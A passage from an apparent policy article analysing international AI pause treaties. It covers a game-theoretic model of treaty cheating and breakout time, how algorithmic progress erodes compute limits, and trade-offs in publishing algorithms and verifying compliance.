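| None | 18.9 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months, when too little of the pause remains for cheating to succeed |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never starts |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 months |
| The leader needs two months to restart after catching a cheater | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
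| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

Gan suggests that an agreement include cheaper monitoring, a faster response and a promise by both sides to do the same amount of safety research. The agreement could also require inspectors to meet a stricter standard each year, or end the pause sooner.

The dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration, so the direction of each change is more informative than the number of months. He also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is a victory in itself. In his main example, a follower that cheated throughout the pause would pull ahead, but the leader would restart and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack.

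Export controls that Beijing sees as containment would also make a pause easier to maintain, because a follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up.

### What better algorithms do to a limit on computing power

The draft treaty would restrict research as well as training because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that needs a 10,000-chip site today would need about 1,000 chips in two years, too few for satellites to find reliably.

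Better methods also shorten breakout time. After three years of a pause, the secret effort would take five months if methods had not improved, but about a week if they had kept improving at that rate. If a ban on research slowed improvement to a tenth of its usual rate, the effort would take nearly four months, and the 10,000-chip run would still need more than 1,000 chips for about 21 years. Even a research ban that people sometimes broke could therefore protect the limit on computing power.

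A treaty could also lower the limit as methods improve, though each reduction would bring more people under it. Astral Codex Ten warns that agreements between rivals who don't trust each other become impossible once a university's computers can train dangerous AI. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that governments might have to cap or redesign consumer chips if production looked likely to double.

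Plan A makes this problem harder by requiring companies to publish their algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, gives rough estimates of the gains and losses from secrecy.

| Policy on algorithms | Share of AI progress that hidden projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all of them | 38% | 90% |
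| Show them to selected auditors, who publish edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| Keep them secret | 7% | 0% |

The author accepts the larger leak because regulators and outside researchers need to understand the models to make good rules. This trade-off is reasonable only while hidden projects have too few chips to make much use of what they learn.

### Would catching a cheater be enough?

Supporters of a treaty argue that imperfect checks are good enough if they catch cheating before the cheater benefits. Gan's example supports them, since a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter a rational government. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To bring that below 10%, inspectors would have to uncover a secret effort within about five months on average. Inspections that fast would cost each country 5.2 in the example's units, more than three times what it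 gains from the pause.

The threatened punishment must also be believable. In Gan's game, the punishment for cheating is a return to racing. When he raised the risk of catastrophe in a race to 80%, the leader preferred to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, so at first no amount of inspection could deter cheating. The threat became believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation stopped being worthwhile about four months after that. Governments that fear AI most may therefore need another punishment, such as sanctions or the destruction of data centres.

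Critics reply that if self-improving AI could give a country a decisive lead within weeks, governments might have too little time to act even if inspectors discovered the breakout the next day. *AI breakout time* estimates that AI could fully automate its own improvement in one to two years at current rates, so a pause at today's level would not provide the two to three years of breakout time that the post recommends. The post therefore favors deleting the most capable models, including GPT-6, a step companies would resist much more than inspections.

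The critics' argument is strong against a pause that starts at today's frontier and lets the number of usable chips keep growing. It is much weaker against a limit set well below the dangerous level, with inspectors tracking new chips, because a hidden project would then need years to reach that level.

Even good inspections could not stop a country from leaving openly and using all its registered chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives about a 50% chance that a slowdown agreement would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years, compared with about a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake it. If a country left openly, the others would know at once, but their time to respond would depend on how low the limit had been and how many chips the country had added during the pause.
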